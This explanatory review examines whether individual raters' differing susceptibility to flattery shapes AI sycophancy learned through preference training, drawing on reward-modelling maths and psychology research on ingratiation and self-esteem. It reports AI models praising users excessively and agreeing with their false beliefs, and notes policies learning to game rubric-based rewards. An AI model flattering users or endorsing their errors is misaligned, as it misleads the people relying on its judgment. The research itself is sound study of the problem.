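# Individual differences in susceptibility to flattery and their effect on sycophancy in preference training

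## Flattery, sycophancy and training on human preferences

Sycophancy in an AI model is a tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than accuracy or sound judgment supports. Chat assistants learn part of their behaviour from people who compare responses and pick the one they prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 specialists, and 88.7% agreed that learning from human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. The survey did not test whether they are right.

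People differ in how they react to flattery. Those differences might affect the trained model, or only the average reaction might matter. This question is separate from whether flattery works at all.

### Praise and agreement

Flattery is praise beyond what the flatterer believes or the facts support. Many definitions also include a motive. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025), for example, draws on communication research to describe flattery as overt, excessive and often strategic praise that wins the flatterer some benefit. A definition that covers both people and language models has to leave out the motive, because models have no comparable personal interest to advance. The paper attributes their sycophancy to training data, training objectives and design choices.

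Ingratiation is a wider term than flattery and covers any behaviour meant to make a particular person like you. The social psychologist Edward E. Jones, whose 1964 book *Ingratiation* reported the first extensive studies of it, described several tactics. In other-enhancement, the ingratiator emphasises the target's good qualities and ignores the bad ones. Jones thought this worked because people find it hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of them, and that it worked best when the praise was for qualities the target had doubts about. In opinion conformity, the ingratiator agrees with the target's views, relying on people's tendency to like those who think as they do. Jones thought agreement was more effective when the ingratiator seemed to have changed their mind, because the target would infer that their own view had influenced the ingratiator. A current teaching summary from the science-video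 publisher JoVE still lists both tactics and adds that an ingratiator can avoid suspicion by disagreeing on minor points.

An AI model can praise the user, which corresponds to other-enhancement, or side with the user's view, which corresponds to opinion conformity. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on AI sycophancy and similarly distinguished sycophancy towards a user's positions from sycophancy towards the user as a person. Researchers have studied the first more. Of the 70 papers, 44 dealt with models that openly sided with a user's factual or logical error, and only 12 with open praise of the user's abilities, character or work.

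Definitions of sycophancy vary a good deal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts only agreement with a false belief that the user has signalled. *ELEPHANT* (2025) defines "social sycophancy" much more broadly, as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the value people draw from their self-image. Under that definition, a model can be sycophantic just by avoiding a conflict.

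Praise and agreement can come apart within one reply. A model may tell a user that their prices are too low and still call the plan brilliant, or it may accept the prices without a word of praise. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, built a measure for praise alone. They score how much praise a response contains, P, and estimate how much the situation warrants, W, from the quality of the user's contribution compared with what one would expect of that user. Excess praise is whatever remains:

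X = max(0, P − W)

Telling an engineer "Great work" for a simple sum is excessive, though the same praise is warranted for a five-year-old. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised too much in 41.9% of responses to moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% of responses to economics questions and 0.3% of those to chemistry questions. GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on moral reasoning. Most of the praise was for the user's answer or argument, and much less was for their intelligence or effort, so "praise of the person" has to include praise of what the person has said or made. Two experienced schoolteachers, given just a definition of praise, agreed only moderately on which responses overdid it (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

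The distinction matters because findings about praise may not hold for agreement. Some evidence for it comes from models' internal activations. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's activations for responses that showed a behaviour and subtracted the average for responses that did not. The difference is a direction in the model's activation space, and adding it to the activations while the model runs makes the behaviour more common. In Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for agreement with false claims increased that agreement and left praise almost unchanged, while adding the praise direction increased praise and had little effect on agreement. A remedy for one behaviour could therefore leave the other unchanged. Most of the test material was simple arithmetic and plain facts, though the separation also held in harder, multi-turn conversations.

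People also respond differently to flattery and uncritical agreement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked participants to read a conversation between a chatbot and another person and rate the chatbot. The ratings fell into three related clusters, which they named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Participants who rated the chatbot as more obsequious trusted it less, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in two samples of just under 300. The correlations between uncritical agreement and trust were about zero. The participants were reading flattery aimed at someone else, and the person being flattered might respond differently.

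Ye and colleagues point out that two benchmarks rank Google's Gemini at opposite extremes. It is the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that measures whether models give way to factual rebuttals, and the least sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*, which uses questions about personal advice. Such differences make it hard to connect research on flattery with research on AI sycophancy. Experiments on flattery concern praise, almost by definition, while most work on AI sycophancy concerns agreement. Even if some people enjoy compliments more than others do, those people may not prefer a model that gives in on facts.

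### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

Suppose a user wants to spend their savings on a coffee van. To break even, they would have to sell 300 cups a day on a street that already has three cafés. A model produces two responses. Response A calls the plan inspired, accepts the sales target and offers ideas for a name. Response B points out that 300 cups a day is a lot for that street and suggests hiring a van for a month first.

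A rater reads both responses and chooses one. Raters can be paid workers who judge other people's conversations, or users who react to responses in their own. The choice becomes a preference label, which records that this rater preferred A to B but not why. Response A praises the user, agrees with the user and is more cheerful than B, so a vote for A could reflect any of these qualities.

Developers collect many such labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model that assigns a score to any response. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. In words, the larger the difference between two responses' scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring one. In symbols, with r(A) and r(B) for the scores,

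P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The same relation is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a choice:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = r(A) − r(B)

Equal scores mean an even chance, or log-odds of zero. If 60 of 100 raters choose A over B, the odds are 60 to 40 and the log-odds are about 0.41, so the best-fitting scores put A 0.41 above B. A difference of 1 would correspond to about 73 votes in 100. Adding ten points to the score of every response to the same prompt changes nothing, because only the differences between scores matter.

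Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The model is meant to score responses no rater has seen, and it does so using features that recur across the labels. If raters tend to choose the more flattering of two otherwise equally good responses, the reward model can learn to give flattery extra points, whatever the topic. The reward gap is the average score of flattering or agreeing responses minus that of candid or correcting ones. To define it for agreement, Shapira and colleagues take prompts where the user holds a false belief and compare the mean score of responses that endorse the belief with the mean score of responses that correct it.

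The last step trains the assistant itself, which researchers call the policy. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left unchecked, this could pull the policy a long way from ordinary, sensible text, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the standard form that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training maximises

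average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

where the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved. A larger β makes the penalty weaker and the push towards high scores stronger. Developers can also skip this training and have the model write several responses to each prompt, keeping the one with the highest score. Either way, a modest reward gap for flattery can grow into a larger change in behaviour.

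The whole procedure, from comparisons to policy, goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

### How much human preference data can explain

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two others alongside RLHF. Verifiable rewards come from checking an answer directly, for instance against a known solution to a mathematics problem. Rubric rewards come from an AI judge that assesses an answer against explicit quality criteria, one by one. Verifiable rewards have become the dominant approach for reasoning tasks, according to *PaperGym* (2026).

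Written principles also guide training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large bodies of text, as aimed at the values in a document called Claude's constitution. It also mentions crowd workers whose tasks include "preference selection". Its account of training does not specify how much each signal counts, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the models' remaining sycophancy might be due to human raters.

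The kind of task is a better clue. A program can check answers in mathematics and code, so a reward for agreeing with a user's mistake would be an error in the checker, as Shapira and colleagues note. A learned reward that favours agreement, however, may accurately reflect what raters chose. Rubrics extend training to questions that no program can check, such as advice on a coffee van, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that rubrics remain proxies. It also says that the policy learns to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, which may differ from giving good answers. An AI judge may also have been trained on human preferences, which could reintroduce some of the raters' taste for flattery.

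Human preference data is thus likely to matter most for open-ended advice and personal conversation, and least where a checker can verify the answer. Similarly, Vennemeyer and colleagues found high rates of excess praise on moral reasoning and low rates on economics and chemistry. This fits the idea that raters are responsible for the excess praise but does not establish it, since moral reasoning also leaves more room for praise of any kind.

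### Three questions in one

Whether individual differences in susceptibility to flattery affect sycophancy depends on three things that are easy to run together.

1. Does the average rater reward flattery?
2. Do raters differ in a stable way?
3. Does that difference change what the model learns?

Susceptibility here means how much flattery raises a person's odds of preferring a response when the response's other qualities are held fixed. It is "stable" if a person's susceptibility is about the same across prompts and days. Without this stability, apparent differences between raters could be due to chance or mood.

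A group's average ratings can be reliable even when its members disagree widely. Ye and colleagues asked experts to rate how sycophantic 24 model behaviours were. The reliability of the group's average ratings was 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for a single expert's ratings. Rating sycophancy is different from choosing a preferred response, but preference labels could show the same pattern, with a clear overall preference despite little agreement between individuals.

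A yes to the first question does not settle the third. Suppose two panels of raters judge the coffee-van responses. On the first panel, every rater has a 60% chance of choosing the flattering response. On the second, half the raters choose it 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, so the average is also 60%. If every rater supplies the same number of labels and the developer trains one reward model on the pooled labels, the model scores the flattering response 0.41 above the candid one with either panel. The differences among raters on the second panel do not change what the model learns about this pair of responses.

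The learned reward also depends on who supplies the labels. If the susceptible half of the second panel supplies three quarters of them, the flattering response wins 75% of the comparisons and its lead in reward rises from 0.41 to about 1.10, even though no labeller's preferences have changed. If a developer instead fitted a separate reward to each half, the flattering response would lead by about 2.20 in one and trail by about 0.85 in the other. A policy trained on the first would have a much stronger incentive to flatter than one trained on the pooled labels.

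## When flattery works and when it backfires

Psychologists have studied flattery since the 1960s. On average, people like someone more for flattering them, but the effect is fairly small and depends on the situation. It is weaker when the flatterer's motive is obvious. Observers, who watch someone else (the target) receive the praise, can even come to dislike the flatterer.

### The average effect

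In *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, a meta-analysis, Gordon (1996) pooled the results of many studies to estimate the overall effect of ingratiation. It slightly improved people's evaluations of the ingratiator's performance and had a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked the ingratiator. Praise alone follows the same pattern. Cavazza and Guidetti, in *Captatio Benevolentiae*, summarise Gordon's result as a gain in liking and a much smaller gain in perceived competence.

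An annotated bibliography on an online forum, *Political Skills which Increase Income*, reproduces Gordon's effect sizes from 69 studies. The effect sizes are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. Flattery had an effect of 0.31, and agreeing with the target's opinions had an effect of 0.23. Doing favours barely raised ratings (0.05), and self-promotion slightly lowered them (−0.17). The post does not give separate figures for liking and performance.

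With a d of 0.31, the ratings given by people who met a flatterer overlap heavily with those given by people who did not. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the flattery group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 59 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. For agreement, the figure is about 56. These figures are only a rough guide to how often raters would choose a flattering response, because they compare different people, whereas a rater producing a preference label compares two responses.

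Praise and agreement therefore had similar average effects when people used them on each other. This gives some reason to expect raters, on average, to reward both in an AI model.

The difference between liking someone and evaluating their performance may matter more. A rater who compares two answers is judging their quality, which is closer to evaluating performance. Gordon's smaller effect, the one on performance evaluations, may therefore better predict what raters do, at least when they take seriously the instruction to judge quality.

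Gordon also found that the effect varied with several features of the situation, including whether the ingratiator was addressing a superior, a subordinate or an equal. According to *Political Skills which Increase Income*, flattery was the most effective tactic with all three. Its lead was largest with superiors, while agreement did almost as well with equals. Ingratiation also worked less well when people could easily see what the ingratiator was doing, although it generally kept some of its effect.

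Effects were also much larger in laboratories than in workplaces, where the average effect was negative. According to a comment under the forum post, setting no longer predicted the effect significantly once Gordon had controlled for transparency. Flattery may do badly at work mainly because colleagues find it easier to spot, and less because they have an ongoing relationship with the flatterer.

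Later meta-analyses do not find a negative effect in the field. Peck and Levashina (2017) review two of them in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*. A team led by Chad Higgins found that ingratiation correlated with work-related ratings at 0.33 in laboratory studies and 0.21 in field studies. A team led by Murray Barrick looked at impression management, the wider category of any attempt to control the impression one makes, and found correlations with ratings of 0.30 in the laboratory and 0.36 in the field, a difference they considered insignificant. Peck and Levashina's own results showed a somewhat stronger effect on interview ratings in the laboratory. They had expected this because real interviewers, unlike participants in a mock interview, have to answer for the people they hire. Like mock interviewers, people comparing chatbot responses usually have little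 at stake, so the laboratory figures may be more relevant here.

### Why targets believe what observers doubt

If an employee tells a manager that her presentation was brilliant, the manager may simply be pleased. A colleague who overhears is more likely to wonder whether the employee wants a promotion.

In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, the social psychologist Roos Vonk describes how targets of flattery are less suspicious of it than observers are. Observers tend to notice ingratiation quickly, especially when a person of lower status praises someone of higher status, because the flatterer's dependence on the target suggests a possible motive. Researchers can measure this difference by directing praise at some participants while others watch. Both groups encounter the same words, so any difference in their judgments has to come from whether they were praised or watching.

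In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), Vonk argues that targets believe compliments because they want to think well of themselves, and doubting the flatterer's sincerity would spoil the pleasure. Observers get nothing from believing the compliment, so they are freer to doubt it. Later work on flattery relies heavily on this account. Vonk also thinks people often ingratiate themselves without being aware of it, in which case both parties leave the conversation feeling that they get along well, and neither has much reason to question the flattery.

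*Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) points out that flattery can make the target feel indebted, and a favour is one way to repay the debt. Most people already think well of themselves, so praise tends to sound accurate to them and they often don't question the motive behind it.

Job interviews provide a test outside the psychology laboratory, because sometimes the interviewer rates the candidate and sometimes an observer does. Peck and Levashina combined 42 effect sizes from 18 articles, with a total sample of 8,635, and found that impression management had a stronger effect on interview ratings when the interviewer did the rating than when an observer did.

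The researchers had considered reasons why interviewers might be more or less swayed by charm than observers. An interviewer has to ask questions, follow the answers and score the candidate at once, which may leave little attention for separating charm from evidence. But participants in a conversation also listen more actively than bystanders, so they might be better at discounting charm. The data fit the first argument better.

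The interview result only partly supports Vonk's account, because overload has nothing to do with vanity. Peck and Levashina also counted boasting as impression management, so some of the difference between targets and observers may come from candidates praising themselves. An earlier meta-analysis they cite found that, in structured interviews, self-promotion had a correlation of 0.26 with ratings, compared with 0.13 for tactics directed at the interviewer, such as praise and agreement. In Peck and Levashina's own data, tactics like praise and agreement were more effective with supervisors rating job performance than with interviewers. Supervisors have seen an employee's work for months and can discount boasts about it, but knowing the work does not stop them from liking the employee.

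Among raters of AI responses, users who judge their own conversations are targets, and paid workers who judge other people's are observers.

### Why flattery can survive disbelief

People who recognise flattery may still respond to it. *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, a 2010 paper by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, tested this with a fictional department store's leaflet, which complimented readers on their sense of style. The compliment could not have been sincere, since the writer knew nothing about the readers and the store plainly wanted their business. Participants overwhelmingly recognised this, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*.

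Chan and Sengupta distinguished people's implicit attitude to the leaflet, which is immediate and automatic, from their explicit attitude, which forms after some thought, when they can allow for the flatterer's motive. To separate the two, the researchers gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, and let others take as long as they liked. The hurried group judged both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010).

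In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Among those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back to choose three days later. Chan and Sengupta had predicted an increase because they expected the considered judgment to be harder to recall after three days, leaving the automatic liking with more influence on the choice.

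Participants who chose immediately after seeing through the flattery corrected their first reaction until the flattery made little difference, but they did not punish the store for it. The correction then wore off.

The liking was also fairly resistant to bad news. When participants learned that the store had high prices and a narrow range of clothes, their explicit attitudes became less favourable, but their implicit attitudes did not. Scientific American adds that implicit attitudes predicted whether participants expected to shop at the store or join its club better than explicit ones did. These were small studies of a low-stakes decision, and one had only 55 participants, all students, according to HKUST. Limiting people to five seconds is also an imperfect way to measure implicit attitudes, since they may just answer carelessly when rushed.

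A further test supports the idea that flattery works by making people feel good about themselves. If so, it should have less effect on people who already feel good. Before seeing the leaflet, some participants wrote about a trait they valued in themselves, and others wrote about something they wanted to change about their personality. The flattery affected implicit attitudes less in those who had affirmed themselves than in those who had criticised themselves. The writing task changed how participants felt only temporarily, so the test does not show how people with lasting high or low self-esteem respond.

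How quickly people judge responses could matter for preference labels. A user who clicks thumbs-up within a few seconds resembles the hurried participants. A paid rater with a written checklist and several minutes per comparison has more opportunity to correct for flattery, if they notice it.

### When praise causes dislike

Suspicion can damage the flatterer's standing. In the sales research that Cavazza and Guidetti review, a compliment loses its persuasive effect, or even has the opposite effect, when the customer suspects the salesperson of an ulterior motive. Customers are more suspicious of a compliment before a purchase, when it looks like part of the sales pitch, than afterwards, when the salesperson already has the money. These results are compatible with the leaflet experiments if suspicion mainly lowers a person's considered opinion, because a shopper has to respond face to face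 moments after noticing the motive, without a three-day delay in which to forget it.

Observers can be much harsher. Vonk (1998), in *The slime effect*, asked people to judge someone who behaved pleasantly towards superiors and unpleasantly towards subordinates. Participants found this person extremely dislikeable and "slimy". In a third experiment, pleasant behaviour towards a superior made participants suspect an ulterior motive, and unpleasant behaviour towards a subordinate then confirmed their suspicion. In a fourth, participants wrongly recalled or perceived the person as more pleasant towards superiors. In a fifth, they noticed the "licking upward-kicking downward" pattern spontaneously, however much time they had to process the information.

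The strongest dislike in these experiments depended on the contrast between the two kinds of behaviour. Being nice to the boss has a milder effect by itself. In a follow-up, *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* (Vonk, 1999), 129 people judged 20 behaviours and evaluated likeable ones more moderately when they were directed at a superior. The fifth experiment from 1998 also suggests that observers can become suspicious without deliberating. By contrast, having time to think reduced the effect of the praise on readers of Chan and Sengupta's leaflet.

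Observers may dislike a flatterer even when they consider the praise sincere. Chan and Sengupta (2013), in *Observing flattery*, proposed that hearing someone else receive a compliment prompts an automatic comparison with that person, which causes envy. In four experiments, participants observed a salesperson complimenting another customer on her dress sense. Their implicit reactions to the salesperson were more negative when the other customer was similar to them, but their explicit attitudes did not show this bias (summarised in HKUST, 2016). The effect of similarity points to envy, since people feel more envy toward those who resemble them.

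Compliments that seemed sincere produced benign envy, which makes people want to improve themselves, while those that seemed insincere produced malicious envy, a wish to harm the person they envy. Both kinds of envy were frustrating, and in both cases the participants' immediate reaction was to dislike the salesperson and the customer.

The observers' later behavior was less hostile. After overhearing the compliment, they were more willing to buy a stylish, expensive pair of jeans instead of a cheaper, plainer pair. This tendency was stronger after a delay, when they no longer connected the purchase with the salesperson. Buying the jeans helped them feel fashionable, but it would also have benefited the salesperson whose remark had annoyed them. An observer's opinion of a flatterer therefore doesn't reliably predict how the observer will behave.

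Observers do not always react badly to flattery. Cavazza and Guidetti gave 63 university students a speech by a fictitious candidate in a student election. In one version, the candidate said they had always valued students in the participants' own department. In another, the candidate complimented philosophy students instead, and no participant studied philosophy. A third version contained no compliment. Students whose own department was complimented rated the candidate highest, and those given the version without a compliment rated the candidate lowest. Ratings from students who saw philosophy students complimented fell in between and did not differ significantly from those of either group.

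The researchers repeated the experiment with two groups that had less in common, students and farmers. They recruited 175 students and excluded the 41 who could not remember which audience the candidate had addressed. This time flattery improved the candidate's ratings among observers as well as targets. Cavazza and Guidetti propose that people attribute to a speaker the warmth the speaker expresses towards others. The compliment was mild and directed at a whole group. In the first experiment it did not make participants more suspicious, which may be why it did no damage. Observers seem to dislike flattery only when the flatterer's motive is visible or the compliment invites a hurtful personal comparison.

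Flattery can also damage the target's reputation. Rogers and colleagues ran seven studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in all, on how people see leaders who do favours for those who flatter them. Observers often concluded that the leader had naively believed the flattery, because they assumed a capable leader would share their scepticism. They saw such leaders as less competent, felt less committed to them and thought the organisation less fair.

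The effect on warmth was mixed. Granting a favour can look generous, and leaders the observers did not know well could gain from it. When the leader was established, observers were more aware of the people who had lost out. Rogers and colleagues also varied the type of flattery, who lost out because of the favour, and whether the leader appeared to understand the flatterer's motives. Each affected how much the favour harmed the leader.

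Workplace research reports the same split between the people who receive ingratiation and those who see it. Kim (2019) calls ingratiating behaviour towards a supervisor "a double-edged sword", because it builds a good relationship with the supervisor but third parties often think badly of it. *When and How Ingratiation Boosts Coworker-Directed Cooperative Behavior* (2026) lists better performance evaluations, higher pay and promotion among the benefits of ingratiation, but it also lists cases in which superiors undermined the ingratiator. Newcomers who ingratiate too much can find it harder to settle in.

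The lower trust in obsequious chatbots that Rehani and colleagues found is what this research would predict, since their participants were observers.

### Computers as flatterers

Flattery can work even when it comes from a computer. In an experiment described in *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 participants worked on a cooperative task with a computer and received sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. Those in the flattery group knew that the compliments had no connection with what they did. They still reported a better mood and better performance than the generic group, and thought more highly of both the interaction and the computer. Their responses were similar to those of participants who received sincere praise.

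Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person. But they compared their results with earlier findings about human flatterers instead of including one in the experiment. The sample was also small. Three equal groups would have had about 14 people each, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly one standard deviation but not one of 0.31 standard deviations, the average effect in Gordon's data. Flattery and sincere praise could therefore have seemed similar only because the sample was too small to show a difference.

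Later results are mixed. Lee (2008) had participants play a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. Some received only factual feedback, and others also received praise. According to *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson*, a study of how people respond to virtual characters, the praise improved participants' overall impression of the computer and their rating of its performance. The same paper cites an experiment by Johnson, Gardner and colleagues in which only participants with a lot of computer experience reacted to a flattering computer as they would to a flattering person, although experienced users might be expected to be the most sceptical.

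*Sincere praise and flattery* (2023) used a more lifelike flatterer, an animated face, and did find a difference between the two kinds of praise. Participants recognised the flattery and considered it less reliable than sincere praise. Flattery made them happier than the control feedback did and increased their preference for the face that gave it, but sincere praise had a stronger effect on both. As in the leaflet studies, people can recognise flattery and still enjoy it. The result also means that flattery works less well when people recognise it, a difference that Fogg and Nass's experiment was probably too small to detect.

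Two experiments in Hiroshima examined both whether people liked a flattering computer and whether they did what it suggested. In the first, 72 participants played a quiz game with a computer that sometimes suggested their answer might be wrong, and the researchers counted how often they changed it. In the second, 60 participants each thought of an animal, and the computer asked questions to try to guess it. The computer's messages were flattering, critical or neutral, and at the end it asked participants to add as much to its database as they were willing to. The researchers expected people to repay the flattery by accepting the computer's suggestions and requests more often.

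The type of message made no difference to how often participants accepted either. The flattering computer did not receive especially high ratings, although participants felt calmer and more relaxed with it.

Fogg and Nass (1997) had found reciprocity of this sort in another experiment, reported in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*. Participants gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different computer, and they worked longer and better for it. That computer had provided help, however, whereas the Hiroshima computer had only provided compliments. Useful help may create an obligation that praise does not. In Gordon's data on people, flattery had a larger effect than favours, but those figures measure how people judged the ingratiator, not what they did in return.

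Criticism had the clearest effect on liking in the Hiroshima study, where participants rated the critical computer as less likeable than the other two. If raters of AI responses react the same way, some of the reward gap between flattering and candid responses may come from a dislike of criticism, even among people who care little for praise.

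## Which people respond more to flattery

Much of the research on who responds most to praise concerns self-esteem, and two theories make different predictions about its effect. According to self-enhancement theory, everyone wants to think well of themselves and so prefers praise to criticism. According to self-verification theory, people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when their self-image is negative. Someone who believes they are bad with money would then prefer a friend who agrees over one who says they are good with it.

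Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, give two reasons why someone with a low opinion of themselves would want it confirmed. People rely on a stable picture of themselves to navigate social life, so evidence against that picture is unsettling. Being overrated is also a practical risk, because others may then expect more than a person can deliver.

Both theories predict that people with high self-esteem will welcome praise. They disagree about people with low self-esteem, and self-enhancement theory has two versions. The simple version predicts that people with low self-esteem want praise as much as anyone else, and the compensatory version predicts that they want it more because they get so little. Low self-esteem could therefore make a person more susceptible to flattery, make them less susceptible, or make no difference. The compensatory version is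 close to the popular idea that insecure people are easily flattered, but Swann, Pelham and Krull found little support for it in earlier research.

### Average reactions and differences between people

Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, combined the studies that could distinguish between the two theories. These studies measured participants' self-views and compared reactions to positive and negative evaluations. Kwang and Swann calculated a main effect and an interaction for each study.

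The main effect is the average difference between reactions to praise and to criticism across all self-views. The interaction is how much that difference varies with self-view. Suppose people with positive self-views rate a flatterer 8 out of 10 and a critic 4, while an equal number of people with negative self-views rate both 6. The flatterer averages 7 and the critic 5, so the main effect is two points. There is also an interaction, because the first group prefers the flatterer by four points and the second has no preference. If both groups had rated the flatterer 7 and the critic 5, the main effect would be the same, with no interaction.

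Self-enhancement theory predicts a main effect, which in preference training corresponds to the average rater's taste for flattery. Self-verification theory predicts an interaction, which corresponds to differences in that taste that correlate with raters' self-views. Kwang and Swann expressed both effects as correlations, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a perfect relationship.

| Type of reaction | Main effect of praise | Interaction with self-view |
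|---|---|---|
| Feelings (25 studies) | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Judgments, mostly of accuracy and cause (38 studies) | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Choice of feedback or evaluator (19 studies) | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Self-view had a small effect on how praise made people feel and a larger one on whether they believed it. Liking for the evaluator, which Kwang and Swann classed as a feeling, showed both effects about equally (0.34 and 0.35). None of these effects is large. The interaction of 0.30, for example, accounts for only 9% of the variation in people's judgments (the square of the correlation).

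Swann, who had developed self-verification theory, decided with Kwang which studies were fair tests of it. For example, they excluded seven studies of judgments, which raised the interaction from 0.25 to 0.30. The broad pattern does not depend on those decisions, because with every study included, the main effect was still larger for feelings and the interaction was still larger for judgments.

Kwang and Swann also estimate that about 70% of people in an ordinary sample have positive self-views. A study that does not measure self-views may therefore find that people like praise on average simply because most participants agree with it. The average effect of flattery in Gordon's meta-analysis could likewise combine a larger effect on most people with little or no effect on the rest.

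Most of these studies compared praise with criticism, and the praise was not necessarily excessive. In 1978, Colman and Olver tested the two theories on flattery itself. People with high self-esteem responded more favourably to flattery than people with low self-esteem, which supported consistency theory, the forerunner of self-verification theory.

### Enjoying praise without believing it

Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987), in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, measured feelings and judgments in the same people. They recruited about 100 students who scored in the top or bottom fifth on a questionnaire about social confidence. Each student read a passage aloud in front of a one-way mirror, believing that an evaluator behind it could see but not hear them. Five minutes later, the student received a handwritten evaluation describing them as either socially confident or anxious and unsure.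 The researchers had written both versions in advance.

Confident students rated the favourable evaluation as more accurate than the unfavourable one, with averages of 32 and 11 on a scale from 5 to 45. Unconfident students rated the unfavourable evaluation as more accurate, with an average of 29 compared with 21 for the favourable one. But both groups were in a better mood after receiving the favourable evaluation.

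Liking for the evaluator fell between the two. Both groups gave the favourable evaluator 12.9, but confident students gave the unfavourable evaluator 7.0 and unconfident students gave 10.1. The preference for the favourable evaluator was therefore about twice as large among confident students, but only because they rated the unfavourable one lower. If raters of AI responses behave similarly, those with high self-esteem may widen the reward gap mainly by marking candid responses down. The experiment had no neutral evaluation, so it cannot show how much of either group's preference came from enjoying praise.

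The order of the questions also affected how students reported feeling. Among students who answered the mood questions first, moods differed by about 15 points on an 89-point scale depending on which evaluation they had received. Among those who first judged the evaluation's accuracy, the difference was only 5 points. The difference in liking was also smaller in this group, at 2.2 points instead of 5.6. Judgments of accuracy did not depend on the order. Swann and colleagues could not tell whether the feelings faded with time or because the students had thought about accuracy. If thinking was the cause, a labelling form that asks about accuracy before overall preference might reduce the influence of praise.

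These results probably overstate how much self-esteem would matter in an ordinary group of raters, because the researchers left out the middle three fifths of the students. The study also included few students with truly negative self-views. The unconfident group's average score was only two points below the midpoint of the questionnaire.

### Quick clicks and considered choices

A preference label could reflect a feeling, a judgment or both. Ashokkumar and Swann argue in *The Saboteur Within* that the feeling comes first, because people like praise as soon as they recognise it as praise, while checking it against their view of themselves takes longer and requires attention.

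In experiments from 1990, participants chose between an evaluator who had praised them and one who had criticised them. Those who had to choose quickly picked the one who had praised them, whatever their self-view. With more time, those with negative self-views chose the critic. Other participants had to rehearse a phone number while choosing, and this mental load had the same effect as hurrying. In a 1992 study, participants thought aloud into a tape recorder as they made the choice. Even those with negative self-views were at first attracted by the favourable evaluation, then became wary of it. People who read the leaflet in Chan and Sengupta's study also reacted warmly at first and corrected for the flattery when they had time to think.

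If raters click thumbs-up mostly on feeling, nearly all of them should favour the flattering response, and self-esteem should make little difference. If they deliberate first, the average preference for flattery should be smaller and the differences between raters larger, with the strongest preference among people who already think well of themselves. Giving raters more time might therefore reduce the average reward for flattery and increase the disagreement about it.

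Kwang and Swann's figures for feedback seeking give some idea of which is more likely. When participants rated how much they wanted to read each piece of feedback, the main effect was larger than the interaction (0.41 against 0.27). When they had to choose which feedback to see, the interaction was larger (0.32 against 0.18). Choosing between two AI responses resembles the second task, while giving a single response a thumbs-up is more like the first. However, participants in these studies were choosing what to read, whereas a rater has already read both responses. Some of the rating studies were also tiny, including one with 21 participants and another with 10.

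The risk of rejection also affected which motive was stronger. In dating and other relationships where a poor opinion might lead to a break-up, people were happier with partners who viewed them positively, and their self-view made little difference (0.31 against 0.08). In more secure marriages, relationship quality depended more on whether partners saw people as they saw themselves (0.19, against 0.05 for positive views). A chatbot cannot leave its user, so users with low self-esteem may feel free to prefer a candid response. However, these studies did not involve chatbots, and some users may still experience a chatbot's criticism as rejection.

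Not everyone feels good when praised, either. Ashokkumar and Swann cite an experiment in which people with negative self-views showed the blood-pressure changes and facial expressions of someone under threat when they received positive feedback. In another, people with low self-esteem reported feeling anxious after a success. Even quick emotional reactions may therefore vary more between people than the average suggests.

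All of this applies mainly to users who rate responses in their own conversations, because praise for someone else cannot match or contradict a rater's view of themselves.

### The subject of the praise

People rarely think equally well of all their attributes. Swann, Pelham and Krull asked 486 students to rate themselves on five attributes, including intelligence, sporting ability and social skill. Of those with very low overall self-esteem, 80% gave themselves at least one positive rating. Of those with very high self-esteem, 65% gave themselves at least one negative rating.

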